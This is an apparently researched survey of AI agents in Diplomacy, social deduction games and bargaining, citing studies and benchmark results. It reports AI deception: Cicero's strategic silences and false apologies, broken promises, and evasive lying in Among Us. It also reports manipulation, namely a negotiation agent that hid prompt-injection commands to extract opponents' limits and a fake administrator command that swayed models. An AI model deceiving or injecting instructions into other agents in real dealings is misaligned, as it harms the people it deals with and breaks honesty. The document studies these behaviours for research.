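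Finally, Cicero filters the messages. A group of 16 classifiers checks for nonsense, and in a small test it caught 83% of it. Another filter removes messages that contradict the plan, and a third removes those that would lower Cicero's expected result, for example by warning a player about an attack.

In one example from Bakhtin and colleagues, Cicero, playing France, has asked England to end their fight. If England agrees, Cicero predicts an 85% chance that the English fleet will leave the Channel, and it withdraws its own fleet in return. If England answers that it can't trust France, Cicero predicts an attack and attacks first. If England agrees but asks France to leave two coastal positions, Cicero withdraws the fleet and keeps its armies where they are.

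### Forty games against people

Cicero played 40 games against 82 different people in an anonymous online league between August and October 2022. It averaged 25.8% of the available points per game, more than twice its opponents' average of 12.4%. It ranked in the top 10%, placed second among the 19 participants who played at least five games, and won an eight-game tournament within the league. No player wrote anything during the games to suggest that they thought they were playing a machine, although one voiced a suspicion afterwards.

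The format may have helped Cicero. Players had five minutes to negotiate each turn, which left little time to make detailed plans or question an odd message, and Bakhtin and colleagues say longer negotiations would be a harder test. The games ended in 1908, after eight game years. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that this fixed end favored Cicero and, judging from one sample game, called its tactics mediocre and its strategy worse. One of Cicero's developers, who had placed third in that year's North American championship, replied that expert players considered its tactics extremely strong and its dialogue weaker. The developer also thought the early end had hurt Cicero because it handled endgames well.

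### Tactics or talk?

Wongkamjan and colleagues tested how much dialogue contributed to Cicero's results. They ran 180 games, each among seven copies of Cicero, three of which could send messages. Depending on the game, those three sent ordinary messages, only messages about moves, or random messages from old games. The best kind of message added 0.2 more supply centers than random ones (95% range −0.5 to 0.9), while playing France instead of Russia added 2.8.

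Copies of one program already behave alike, however, so they may need to communicate less than strangers do. In another 24 games, two to four people played and Cicero filled the remaining seats. Cicero won 20. It held 99 of the 168 seats, so if all players had been equally good, it would have won about 14 games on average, with roughly a 1% chance of winning 20 or more. Cicero's advantage varied with the power it played. It averaged 7.9 centers as Austria, compared with 1.0 for people, but 4.1 as Italy, compared with 3.9 for people.

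To measure persuasion, the researchers asked people to enter their planned orders before each round of talks and took Cicero's plans from its internal records. They counted an attempt as successful if the other player dropped the original plan and followed the suggestion. People succeeded in 21.1% of their attempts to persuade other people, but in only 8.6% of their attempts to persuade Cicero. Cicero succeeded in 10.9% of its attempts to persuade people.

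Unlike the players in the 2022 league, these players knew that at least one opponent was a program, and they became good at spotting it as a game went on. They may have given less weight to suggestions from a player they took for a machine. Even so, Cicero won most of its games while persuading people half as often as they persuaded each other, so it probably won through its moves. Because those moves came from its planner, this is good evidence for the search view.

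### Did Cicero deceive people?

Bakhtin and colleagues describe Cicero as largely honest and helpful to the players it talked to, but Cross (2026) writes in *AI Agents Deceived Players to Reach Diplomacy Top 10%* that Cicero learned to make promises it never intended to keep.

This charge is mostly wrong for promises about the current turn, because Cicero's language model wrote each message from the orders that Cicero then planned to submit. Messages could still contradict those orders, and the filter for contradictions caught only 65% of them in a test. Cicero also kept recalculating its plan, so a promise that was true when Cicero sent it could be false by the time orders were due. For later turns, the planner chose no orders, and the language model's information came from a network that imitated people. Cicero could therefore promise an attack next year that it had not planned.

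Cicero went silent when it was about to betray someone, according to Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped to develop it (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026, *AI Finds A Way*). Every honest message it could write would have revealed the plan, so its filter rejected them all. On the next turn, Cicero would often apologize and claim that it hadn't seen the other player's message in time. People frequently accepted this excuse, probably because human players send the same apology after a silence. The excuse was false, but Cicero's rule about honest plans did not cover it because it concerned the past.

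Wongkamjan and colleagues looked for broken commitments by comparing the moves players promised with the moves they made. They found broken commitments in 0.76% of Cicero's messages to people and 1.5% of people's messages to each other. These rates are rough because only about half of the cases their software flagged were real. People nevertheless suspected Cicero more, marking 14.4% of its messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. They were bad at detecting lies, and correctly identified only five in messages between people. They also lied more to Cicero, in about 5% of their messages to it, compared with 2% of their messages to other people.

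Although Cicero seems to have broken its word less often than human players did, it still misled them with silence and false excuses. Its developers had controlled what it said about its plans, but much of the deception in Diplomacy does not require lying about a plan.

### What an expert learned from Diplodocus

Players can also form and break alliances without messages. Meta's no-press program, Diplodocus, came first in a 200-game tournament whose players knew that each game included a program. Zijlstra recalls a game in which he played Austria and Diplodocus played Italy. The program moved into one of his home centers, which players usually treat as an act of war. Then it built two fleets and repeatedly ordered its units to support his, although the support had no tactical use. Zijlstra took this as an offer of friendship and left himself slightly exposed, and Diplodocus immediately launched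 a crippling attack.

Diplodocus also took risks that experienced players avoid. As Germany, normally a land power, it built fleets and attacked Scandinavia, leaving its border with France weak. This worked because most French players decided that a naval Germany was no threat and didn't attack. As England, it once abandoned its whole homeland, which left it unable to build new units, but it later retook the homeland and finished in a very strong position.

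Zijlstra now retreats to easily defended regions such as Scandinavia and Iberia when under attack, instead of holding his home centers no matter what. He suspects the full German opening would raise his average result, but he has not adopted it because he hates the thought of throwing away a game he could otherwise do well in. Dharna and colleagues think this reflects a general difference between training by reward, which favors the best average result, and people, who often prefer a more reliable one. These accounts are one expert's memories of the most surprising games, but they suggest that Diplodocus found good ideas that human players had overlooked.

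### Twenty games as France

Cicero and Diplodocus were specialized systems. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) presents a harness that lets general-purpose models play full-press games without extra training. On each turn, the harness describes the area around every unit, including the nearest enemies and centers to capture. It also stores the model's private diary, its goals, and its rating of every other player from enemy to ally. The models exchange three rounds of messages and then write their orders.

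In the main test, each model played France 20 times, with six copies of Devstral-Small, a model with 24 billion parameters, as the other powers. Games ended in 1925 if nobody had won. The score is

last year alive + centers held + years left when the model won

where the last term is zero for a model that did not win, and the published averages imply that years count from 1900. A model that wins in 1915 with 18 centers gets 25 for never being eliminated, 18 for its centers and 10 for winning ten years early, which makes 53. A model that survives until 1925 with 8 centers gets 25 + 8 = 33.

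| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| o3 | 41.2 ± 3.1 |
| Kimi-K2 | 40.6 ± 3.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.5 ± 2.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38.1 ± 2.5 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 35.4 ± 2.1 |
| Mistral-Small 3.2 | 31.1 ± 1.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 29.4 ± 1.0 |

Survival alone is worth 25 points, so the gaps between models are larger than they look. If Gemma survived every game, it ended with an average of about four centers, only one more than France has at the start. The scores separate strong models from weak ones, but the order of the top four could be due to chance. The scores also have a correlation of 0.65 with the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two answers they prefer. This fits the capability view, although all the opponents were copies of one small model.

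Between 6% and 14% of the models' orders were invalid. The harness listed the legal moves and how a player's units could support each other, but not how they could support another power's units. The models had to work out those support orders themselves, so the orders that alliances depend on were among the hardest to write. Most models made more mistakes as they gained units, but o3 made hardly any more.

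Duffy and colleagues noticed that other players stayed friendly toward o3 even when it had a large army. They wondered whether this was hurting o3's play by making it reluctant to attack its friends, so they repeated the test without messages. Without messages, o3 beat Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points, compared with 0.65 points when the models could talk. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The reported significance levels imply standard errors of about 1.3 and 2.4 points for the two gaps. The gaps differ by about 2.5 points, with a standard error of about 2.8, so the difference could easily be chance.

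### Better prompts and broken promises

The weaker models often ordered their units to hold, or stay where they were. Duffy and colleagues rewrote the prompt three times, pushing harder for attack each time. The last version described the models' units as "conquistadors, not castle guards". The share of Mistral-Small's orders that were holds fell from 59% to 24%. Devstral-Small, playing France, won 9 of 10 games with the last prompt, compared with 3 of 10 with the original. A difference that large would occur by chance only about one time in fifty.

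This supports the harness view, though the new prompts gave strategic advice as well as a clearer description of the game. Other harness changes raised the share of successful orders without such advice. Repeating the list of legal moves helped, and so did omitting earlier orders, which models tended to copy.

The researchers also had GPT-4o identify the promises that four models made in eight games each, and judge from the next set of orders whether the models kept them. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35% of its promises and Kimi-K2 broke 51%. The four models broke 66% to 76% of their promises to support another unit, but only 10% to 30% of their promises to stay neutral. Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models keep the promises that require the least sacrifice. A simpler explanation is that neutrality requires no action, while support requires an exact order that models often get wrong. The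 judge counted a failure to act as a broken promise, so some of the broken promises were probably mistakes. The figures cannot be compared with Cicero's 0.76%, both because they probably include such mistakes and because they are shares of promises rather than of messages.

Models can also be easy to manipulate. In another experiment, a model playing Turkey had one round of talks to win over six hostile powers, all played by Mistral-Small. Lies and sincere apologies worked better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy. A fake administrator's command to obey shifted relationships more than twice as far as the best honest or dishonest argument.

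Descriptions of particular models' behavior are based on less evidence. In June 2025, the online publication Every began streaming *AI Diplomacy*, a series of games featuring 18 models. Every reported that o3 schemed, DeepSeek R1 made colorful threats and Claude often preferred peace to victory. Duffy and colleagues describe a game in which Kimi-K2 bullied Devstral-Small into giving ground and then invaded anyway. In another game, Kimi-K2 gave in to similar demands from o3 and, while being eliminated, shared intelligence with it. Kimi-K2 may have judged the strength of its opponents, but its position also differed greatly between the two games.

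### Training a language model for no-press play

DipLLM (Xu, Chai and colleagues, 2025) is a version of Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, trained to play no-press Diplomacy. The main difficulty is the number of possible orders. Each unit has about 26 options, so three units have about 17,600 combinations (26³). DipLLM chooses an order for one unit at a time, taking its earlier choices into account, so with three units it considers about 26 options three times.

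Its training data came from games played by an older program, with values calculated by a planning method closely related to Cicero's. Training the model and having it choose orders one at a time both improved its results. Against six copies of the older program, where an equal share is 14.3%, the untrained model scored 0.2% when it wrote all its orders at once and 9.9% when it chose them one at a time. Training raised the second figure to 29.4% but the first only to 0.8%.

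In a mixed group of programs, DipLLM won 22.3% of its games and Cicero won 20.5%. These games had no messages and the programs played without search, so the comparison left out two of Cicero's main parts. In a separate test where Cicero could search, DipLLM still won more than an equal share of its games. Xu and colleagues estimate that DipLLM needed only 1.5% as much training data as Cicero, though they had to infer Cicero's total from the computing power it used.

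DipLLM did far better against general-purpose models. In a group with three of them, it won 69.7% of its games, compared with 13.9% for o3-mini, 10.8% for DeepSeek-R1 and 1.8% for GPT-4o. Like QUEEN in chess, DipLLM is a small language model that learned to play well from the results of a search program, which supports the search view. The general-purpose models in this test date from early 2025 or earlier.

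### How people and models negotiate

Wongkamjan and colleagues found that talking to other players helped Cicero little, but it may help people more. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to label eight tactics in messages from about 4,000 human games. Players used each tactic more in years when they gained centers. Gaining centers correlated most strongly with discussing specific moves (0.24), followed by building rapport (0.20). Eventual winners also used the tactics more than losers, even when both held the same number of centers.

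These links are modest, since a correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in yearly gains. They also don't show that talking causes success, because a player with a promising attack has more to discuss, and a player others want as an ally has more messages to answer.

The researchers then gave three small models 1,000 real negotiations and asked each to write the next reply. Magistral, with 24 billion parameters, came closest to the human mix of tactics. A version of Llama trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 was furthest from it, which suggests that practice at mathematics and programming does not by itself teach a model to negotiate like a person. All three models differed from people in how they shared personal thoughts and offered reassurance. Training on 18,420 messages from players who were gaining centers made the models' style more human. None of the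 models played a game, so it is unknown whether the new style would have won them more centers.

### The missing test against people

No published study seems to have tested recent general-purpose models in many full-press games against strong human players. Cicero faced such players, but it was a specialized system from 2022. Duffy and colleagues tested general-purpose models from 2025, but only against other models and mainly as France. Xu and colleagues' results suggest that general-purpose models from early 2025 played no-press Diplomacy well below Cicero's level, but those models are now far behind the leading ones.

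In a useful test, the model would play each of the seven powers equally often, and the researchers would publish the prompt, since prompts changed Devstral-Small's results so much. The test would also need some games in which people know they face a machine and some in which they don't, because this may affect whom they trust. Wongkamjan and colleagues paid players at least $70 for a three-hour game. At that rate, 40 games with one model and six people each would cost about $17,000 in players' fees.

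## Deception and detection in social deduction games

Diplomacy players can hide their plans, but everyone knows who controls which country. In social deduction games, players also hide which team they are on. A few informed players know each other and try to pass as innocent, while the uninformed majority tries to find them by talking and voting. The best-known examples are Werewolf, also called Mafia, and the video game Among Us.

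### How a village finds its werewolves

Game Arena's version of Werewolf has eight players: two Werewolves, a Seer, a Doctor and four ordinary Villagers. Each night, the Doctor protects one player, the Seer learns one player's role, and the Werewolves choose a victim. In the morning, the moderator announces who died and what role they had. The survivors speak in turn, up to twice each, and then vote on whom to exile. The village wins by exiling both Werewolves. The Werewolves win once they make up half of the surviving players.

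A Villager has only talk and votes to go on, and might notice that someone defended a player who turned out to be a Werewolf. The Seer can learn whether a player is a Werewolf, but has to convince the others without becoming the next victim. A Werewolf has to tell a story that fits what an innocent player would know and stick to it for several days.

If the Werewolves killed someone every night and each vote exiled a player at random, the village would have a 24/105 chance of winning, or about 23%. Two of the seven players left at the first vote are Werewolves, so that vote would remove one two times in seven. When Google DeepMind had Gemini 3 Pro play all eight roles, the village won 56.7% of 500 games.

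Under more usual rules, the village won 73.4% of games, which the researchers considered too easy. They attribute this to a simple plan in which the Seer announces their role immediately and the Doctor protects them every night. But the village's win rate fell most, from 72.4% to 60.6%, when tied votes stopped causing a random exile and the speaking and voting order became fixed, even though the Doctor could still protect the same player every night. Small rule changes can therefore shift win rates by role as much as a change in the players' skill might.

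### Rating players who win as a team

In Werewolf, a good player can lose because teammates vote badly, and a strong team can win with a bad player who keeps quiet. Results also depend on which roles a model is assigned. Random assignment evens this out over many games, but a plain average still gives the most weight to the Villager, the most common role, even if models perform about equally well in it.

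Google DeepMind therefore calculates each model's win rate in each role and uses these figures in an imaginary game with three players. Two players each pick a model, aiming for the higher win rate in the chosen role. The third picks the role and gains more when the gap between the two models' win rates is larger. Suppose model A wins 60% of its games as Seer and model B wins 50%, while both win 55% as Villager. The third player will then choose Seer, because the models' win rates differ only in that role.

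A model's rating is its average result against the combinations of rival model and role that come up in an equilibrium of this game. The equilibrium is a correlated one, in which each player receives a suggested choice through a shared random signal and nobody gains by ignoring the suggestion. Many such equilibria exist, and the researchers use the one that spreads its choices most widely, so that one role with noisy results cannot decide the ranking. The best possible rating is about zero, because no model can do much better than break even against an equilibrium.

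| Model | Equilibrium rating | 95% range | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.10% | −0.01 to 0.21 | 151 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | −0.36% | −0.67 to −0.05 | 124 |
| GPT-5.2 | −1.12% | −1.72 to −0.52 | 122 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −1.31% | −1.98 to −0.64 | 110 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −3.67% | −4.33 to −3.01 | 96 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | −5.23% | −6.05 to −4.41 | 50 |
| Grok 4 | −5.28% | −6.17 to −4.39 | 39 |
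| GPT-5 mini | −6.78% | −7.93 to −5.63 | 0 |

These ratings come from 31,472 games and appeared in September 2026. The two Gemini models had already led the public leaderboard on January 22, according to Kelly. The September report covers the same generation of models, so it does not cover the leading models of late 2026.

The Elo ratings come from a simpler method that counts which of two models won in games where one won and the other lost. Both methods rank the models in the same order, so the ranking does not depend on the more elaborate one. The 151-point gap between the top model, Gemini 3 Pro, and the bottom model, GPT-5 mini, means that Gemini 3 Pro won about 70% of the games in which the two had different results. The same two models are 800 points apart in Game Arena's chess ratings, but a chess player is one of two rather than one of eight and so has much more control over the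 result.

The two Gemini models did well in every role, and GPT-5 mini did badly in all of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning were weak as Seer. Google DeepMind suggests that these two models had trouble sharing what they knew without attracting suspicion, which is a problem with persuasion rather than detection.

### What separated the winners at MindGames

MindGames, a competition at the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, attracted 944 agents from 76 teams. One of its four games was Secret Mafia, a six-player version of Werewolf with two Mafia members, a doctor, a detective and two villagers. The others were the three-player prisoner's dilemma; Colonel Blotto, in which two players secretly divide troops among battlefields; and Codenames, in which one partner gives one-word clues to help the other find secret words. One division allowed only open-weight models with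 fewer than 9 billion parameters, and the other allowed any model.

A small model, a version of Qwen3-8B that the team In2AI had trained with rewards from play, won both divisions in the combined ranking for the other three games. It finished ahead of agents that used GPT-5 with prompts alone. This supports the search view's claim that training on the particular game matters, although these agents had little in common with a chess engine.

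Revac_8 won the open division in Secret Mafia, with a win rate of 83% over 52 games. It analyzed the game privately before writing its public message in a separate step. It also kept a graph of who had accused, defended or voted against whom. It chose a tone to suit the situation, such as a more passive one after a failed lie.

Notes and deductions did not always help small models, which apparently have to learn how to use them. *MINDGAMES* describes a team whose small model won 25% of its games with a good prompt, but only 16.7% after the team added notes and deductions about each player. Training the same agent on games played by a stronger model raised its win rate to 45%. Another team found that memory made its untrained 8-billion-parameter model worse.

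The Secret Mafia ranking is poor evidence of skill at deception or detection. Half of the games in the final stage contained at least one invalid action, and games that ended early because of errors lasted fewer than three turns on average, compared with the usual 8 to 12. The top agent among the small models made errors in 4 of its 130 games, while its opponents made errors in 129 and forfeited 61. It may have been good at Mafia, but it also benefited greatly from its opponents' errors.

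### Leaked roles and borrowed opinions

Mafia agents at MindGames often revealed their own role or a teammate's because some of their written reasoning ended up in the public message. Several teams solved this by having the model put its private reasoning in a marked block, which the harness removed before anyone else saw the message.

Agents also lost track of the game. In 45 games of the final stage, an agent tried to protect a player who was already out. One team included the agent's earlier public statements in every prompt, because an agent that forgets its claims may contradict them. According to Kelly, Gemini 3 models have used such contradictions against others by comparing players' statements with their votes.

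The wording of the harness's prompts can also confuse an agent. *Hidden in Plain Text* (Kao, Vats and Davis, 2026) describes a Mafia agent that mistook night for day because the prompt asked it to "vote" in both. It chose its victim as though it were a villager looking for suspects. The researchers fixed this by using different words for the two decisions.

Following the majority is harder to classify as a mistake, because voting against the group draws attention to a Werewolf and wastes a Villager's vote. In Game Arena, players usually settled on a target during the discussion and then voted together, so nearly every model scored close to the maximum on a measure of successful voting. A vote therefore reveals little about what a model had worked out for itself.

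### Are models better at lying than at detecting lies?

In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) cite a 2025 study by Golechha and Garriga-Alonso that rated models separately for deceiving and detecting deception in Among Us. Reasoning models were often much better at deceiving than at detecting. Milkowski and Weninger say similar gaps appear in Werewolf and in Avalon, another game with hidden roles.

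Some results from MindGames seem consistent with this. One agent based on GPT-5 nano won 88% to 96% of its games as Mafia from the start, but at first only 16% as a villager. Better tracking of the game, explicit beliefs about the other players and lessons from earlier games raised its villager win rate to 60%. A different agent, based on GPT-5 mini, improved from 8% to 75% as a villager and from 25% to 63% as Mafia, although these percentages could come from a sample of only 20 games.

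However, much of this gap comes from the rules. In a six-player game with two Mafia members, if players were exiled at random and the doctor and detective had no effect, the village would win only 2/15 of games, or about 13%, and the Mafia would win the other 87%. The GPT-5 nano agent's original results were close to these rates on both sides. They suggest that it was bad at detecting Mafia members, but not that it was good at deceiving villagers.

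In Among Us, crewmates try to finish tasks while impostors kill them, and the players meet to discuss and vote when someone finds a body. Milkowski and Weninger ran 1,100 text-based games among copies of Llama 3.2, with four to eight players, and impostors won more often than crewmates. But some games had five crewmates and three impostors, so impostors needed only two kills to win. In *Among Them* (2025), a similar test with other models, crewmates won 60.6% of 640 games. Claude 3.5 Haiku had the highest win rate as an impostor, at 51%, while Gemini 1.5 Pro won 80% of its games as a crewmate.

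Llama 3.2 rarely told outright lies. Milkowski and Weninger had Gemini classify the model's deceptive statements, and 91.2% were vague or evasive, such as saying it was near a room but didn't really see what happened, while 2.2% were false. Impostors became more evasive as the group ejected more players, but no type of deception was reliably linked to winning. *Lies We Can See* (2026) argues that such findings may depend as much on the researchers' choice of prompts and memory as on the model. It also notes that text-only tests miss deception through actions, and introduces a version of Among Us in Minecraft to study it.

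Several MindGames teams also found their models reluctant to lie and attributed this to training for truthfulness. Newer models differ greatly in their willingness to deceive. In *Four Bridges* (2026), one agent knows which room is deadly and can warn the others or mislead them. Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6 deceived the others in every run, while GPT-5.6 Terra did so in 6% of runs (95% range 2% to 17%). The two Claude models usually suggested the deadly room to someone, whereas Grok 4.6 usually kept quiet or went along with a plan that put someone in it. These figures measure how often models choose to deceive, not how well they do it. GPT-5.6 Terra might play the Werewolf role poorly simply because it prefers to tell the truth.

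It is therefore unclear whether the gap persists in newer models. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash did well on both sides in Game Arena, which suggests that a strong model can be good at both deceiving and detecting, but those ratings do not put the two skills on a common scale. *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (2026) proposes a more direct test of detection. Observers report their beliefs just before and just after an accusation, and the test measures how much their views of both the accused and the accuser change. A good detector should become more suspicious of Werewolves, whether they are accused or accusing, even when its team goes on to lose.

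### Games with people

*Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game* (2023) tested agents with 160 human players. An agent that joined six people won about as often as a person in the same seat. Each win rate came from 100 games, so differences of ten percentage points could have been chance. The people knew which player was the AI. The agents had trained specifically for Werewolf, so the result does not show what a general-purpose model could do.

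Kao and colleagues compared how well people and models deceive in separate games of Mafia. They asked GPT-4 Turbo to name the two Mafia members from transcripts with the roles hidden, taken from 35 games among copies of GPT-4o and 28 games among people. It found at least one of them 52.3% of the time in the GPT-4o games and 58.6% in the human games, compared with about 38% and 40% for random guesses. This is weak evidence for the researchers' conclusion that models deceive better than people. The difference would be less than one standard error even if every transcript were independent, and many were longer or shorter versions of the same game. The GPT-4o players also wrote 110 words per message, while people wrote six, so GPT-4 Turbo had very different material to judge.

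Results were much more lopsided in So Long Sucker, a four-player game that John Nash and three other game theorists designed in 1950. Players form alliances to capture each other's chips, and nobody can win without eventually betraying an ally. *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game* reports on games played on a public website in January and February 2026, with one person against three language models in each game. It reports that people won 535 of 605 completed games (88.4%), compared with the 25% expected if all four players were equally skilled.

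In games among models, Gemini 3 Flash offered to hold other players' chips in an "alliance bank" and then declared the bank closed. It won 70% of the longest games against other models, but only 3.7% against people. The study presents this as evidence that AI deception works on other models but not on people. However, in the games with people, the models directed 86% of their captures at each other. Each model faced two other models and one person, so random targeting would give about 67%, or less once a model was out. People may have won mainly because the models fought each other.

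Another reason for caution is that visitors finished only a tenth of the games they started, and some may have left because they were losing, though few of those who quit had already been eliminated. An earlier post about the games among models, *So Long Sucker*, also gave Gemini a 90% win rate in the longest games instead of 70%, and counted 162 games instead of 146. The game So Long Sucker has no secret teams, so even a reliable result would be more relevant to alliances than to finding a hidden Werewolf.

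## Bargaining with people and with other models

Two people haggling over a used car can both gain if they agree on a price that each prefers to walking away, whereas in the game Werewolf, the werewolves can win only if the village loses.

### Dividing a surplus and enlarging it

A negotiator's reservation price is the worst price they would accept. Suppose a seller will take no less than 60 and a buyer will pay no more than 100. Any price in between benefits both, and the gap of 40 is the bargaining surplus. At a price of 85, the seller gains 25, or 62.5% of the surplus, and the buyer gains 15, or 37.5%. The buyer normally doesn't know the seller's limit, so they can't tell that an offer of 65 might have worked.

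When price is the only issue, the two sides divide a fixed sum. Adding a second issue can increase that sum. Suppose delivery this week is worth 20 to the buyer and costs the seller 5, so including it raises the surplus from 40 to 55. At a price of 95 with delivery, the seller gains 95 − 60 − 5 = 30 and the buyer gains 100 + 20 − 95 = 25, so both do better than at 85 without it. To find such trades, negotiators have to learn what the other side cares about, preferably without revealing their own limits.

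### A tournament of prompts

Early tests of bargaining by language models were small. NegotiationArena (2024) covered four models, according to *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026). In February 2025, MIT held a much larger competition, where people from dozens of countries wrote prompts for agents that all ran on the same model. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) reports that the agents held more than 180,000 negotiations, over a chair, a rental contract and a job offer.

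The agent that claimed the most value was prompted to use prompt injection. It hid commands in its messages that made opponents reveal their bargaining positions. When an opponent then proposed anything worse for the agent than the position it had revealed, the agent asked how it was supposed to do that. Opponents' ratings of the experience put this agent in the bottom 4%.

The prompt with the best combined results had its agent privately work out its priorities, its price limits and the other side's likely aims before it spoke. The agent reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations, one of the highest rates in the competition, and ranked in the 99th percentile for creating value and the 93rd for claiming it. All the agents used the same model, so the differences between them came from their prompts, which supports the harness view.

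### When one side has the better model

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, paired nine models as buyers and sellers of electronic devices, vehicles and real estate in about 20,000 negotiations. To measure how much money a user loses by using a weaker model, they compared 39 cases in which all the relevant pairings had reached a deal. When both sides used DeepSeek-R1, the buyer paid about 6% less than the list price. Against DeepSeek-R1, weaker buyers paid 1% to 2% more than this discounted price, and weaker sellers accepted 7% to 14% less. The buyers' loss was small partly because the discount was only about 6%. The sellers' losses are percentages of the price, so they lost a larger percentage of their profit.

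Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a seller agreed on a quantity and a total payment, and only the buyer knew how strong demand was. When models bargained with copies of themselves, they reached a deal 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of the possible surplus. But they took about three rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in equilibrium. Each round of delay shrinks the surplus in this game, and the extra rounds reduced it by 21% to 34%.

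Liang and Xu ran 480 negotiations between GPT-5.2 and the smaller GPT-5-mini, all of which ended in a deal. GPT-5.2 took 65% of the surplus as seller and 52% as buyer. They also ran 1,440 negotiations among the leading models of three companies, and again all ended in a deal. Averaged over both roles, Gemini 3 Pro took 57% of the surplus, GPT-5.2 took 49% and Qwen3-Max took 44%. As a seller, Qwen3-Max took only 27%. Liang and Xu conclude that a model's provider predicts its share of the surplus better than its capability does, but three models are too few to separate a company's style from its model's skill.

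The models also split the surplus more evenly than in the theoretical equilibrium. When delay hurt the buyer much more than the seller, the buyer got 40% instead of the equilibrium share of 13%. When delay hurt the seller much more, the buyer got 71% instead of 91%. A patient negotiator can hold out for a better deal, but the models only partly used that advantage.

Contests between models don't show whether a good result came from one side's skill or the other's mistakes. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERMS-Bench*, avoided this by having 13 models each bargain 1,800 times with the same simulated counterpart. A program chose the counterpart's prices, and GPT-5.2 only put its decisions into words. In a third of the negotiations, no price could satisfy both sides. These are some of the results for the other two thirds, with a failed negotiation counting as zero surplus:

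| Negotiator | Deals reached | Share of surplus |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 69.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.2% | 66.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 63.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 60.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 53.1% |
| A fixed rule | 99.9% | 38.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 18.9% |

Each offer under the fixed rule moves 30% of the remaining way to its reservation price. In the sale with limits of 60 and 100, Claude Opus 4.6 would buy at about 72 if it got its usual share, and GPT-5.4 would buy at about 79. Nearly all the models reach deals reliably, so the deal rate is no longer a very useful measure of how well they bargain.

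### Letting a model bargain for you

In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees let Claude agents trade belongings on their behalf for a week. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then posted offers and haggled without consulting anyone. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items. The employees then exchanged the goods.

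Anthropic also ran three parallel markets without real exchanges. In two of them, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Using all 782 deals from the four markets, Anthropic estimates that Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did, and bought it for $2.45 less. These differences are substantial given the median price of $12. Haggling may not account for all of the gap, because the agents also chose whom to trade with, and Opus may have found better opportunities.

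People hardly noticed which model they had. They rated the fairness of Opus's deals at 4.05 and Haiku's at 4.06, on a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed markets, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku, a split that could easily be due to chance.

Some people prefer to keep control of their bargaining even when they earn less. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) had 243 people bargain online in groups of three with help from a language model. Groups earned significantly more only when the model could bargain on a player's behalf, but only 19% of participants preferred this option, while 44% preferred advice. The model's proposals created more surplus than people's own, but people who received its advice often changed or ignored it.

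Delegation may also lead others to offer less. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026) reports an experiment in which players labelled human offered an average of 3.30 points to opponents labelled human and 2.37 to opponents labelled AI. When the experiment presented the use of AI as delegation, the average offers were 3.17 and 2.49. A model that bargains well could therefore lose part of its advantage once the other side learns it is an AI.

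### Against trained negotiators

The best comparison with skilled people comes from Zhu, Cui and colleagues, who had GPT-5 negotiate with MBA students at an elite American business school. The students had just completed a negotiation course. In a property sale where price was the only issue, 92% of 89 sessions ended in a deal. In a balanced sample of 68 sessions, GPT-5 took 60.3% of the surplus. But GPT-5 was always the buyer, so the role may explain some of its advantage.

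The second test was a negotiation over a job offer with several issues, and just beforehand the students received extra coaching on trading one issue against another. GPT-5 had a harness that tracked the other side's preferences and planned each round. About 93% of the 55 sessions ended in a deal. In a balanced sample of 40, the students took 53.8% of the surplus, a lead small enough to be chance. Zhu, Cui and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that trained students negotiate about as well as professionals, but no professionals took part.

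In a similar job negotiation, the researchers compared pairs of students with pairs of identical models. The 23 student pairs created an average of 87% of the possible surplus. Copies of GPT-5 created 96%, while copies of Claude Opus 4.5 created 80%, or 90% with the harness. GPT-5 was good at finding trades that help both sides, though copies of one model may understand each other more easily than two strangers do.

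People also seem willing to ask for more than models do. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) summarizes an experiment in which groups of people and groups of models earned similar total surpluses. The models made cautious proposals that the others usually accepted, while people made more demanding proposals that the others rejected more often.

### Which mistakes remain

The most costly mistake is agreeing to a deal that is worse than none. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* gives the example of an agent that paid $900 for an iPhone when its user wanted to spend $500. In Zhu and Sun's experiment, Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its budget in about 12% of cases and o3 in about 3%. Liang and Xu found loss-making agreements in 19.2% of negotiations with their weakest group of models, 0.6% with the middle group and none with the strongest. Nearly all of these agreements involved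 two models that don't reason before answering, and most came from buyers who overestimated what the goods would earn. The strongest models now rarely make this mistake, at least when the prompt states the limit clearly.

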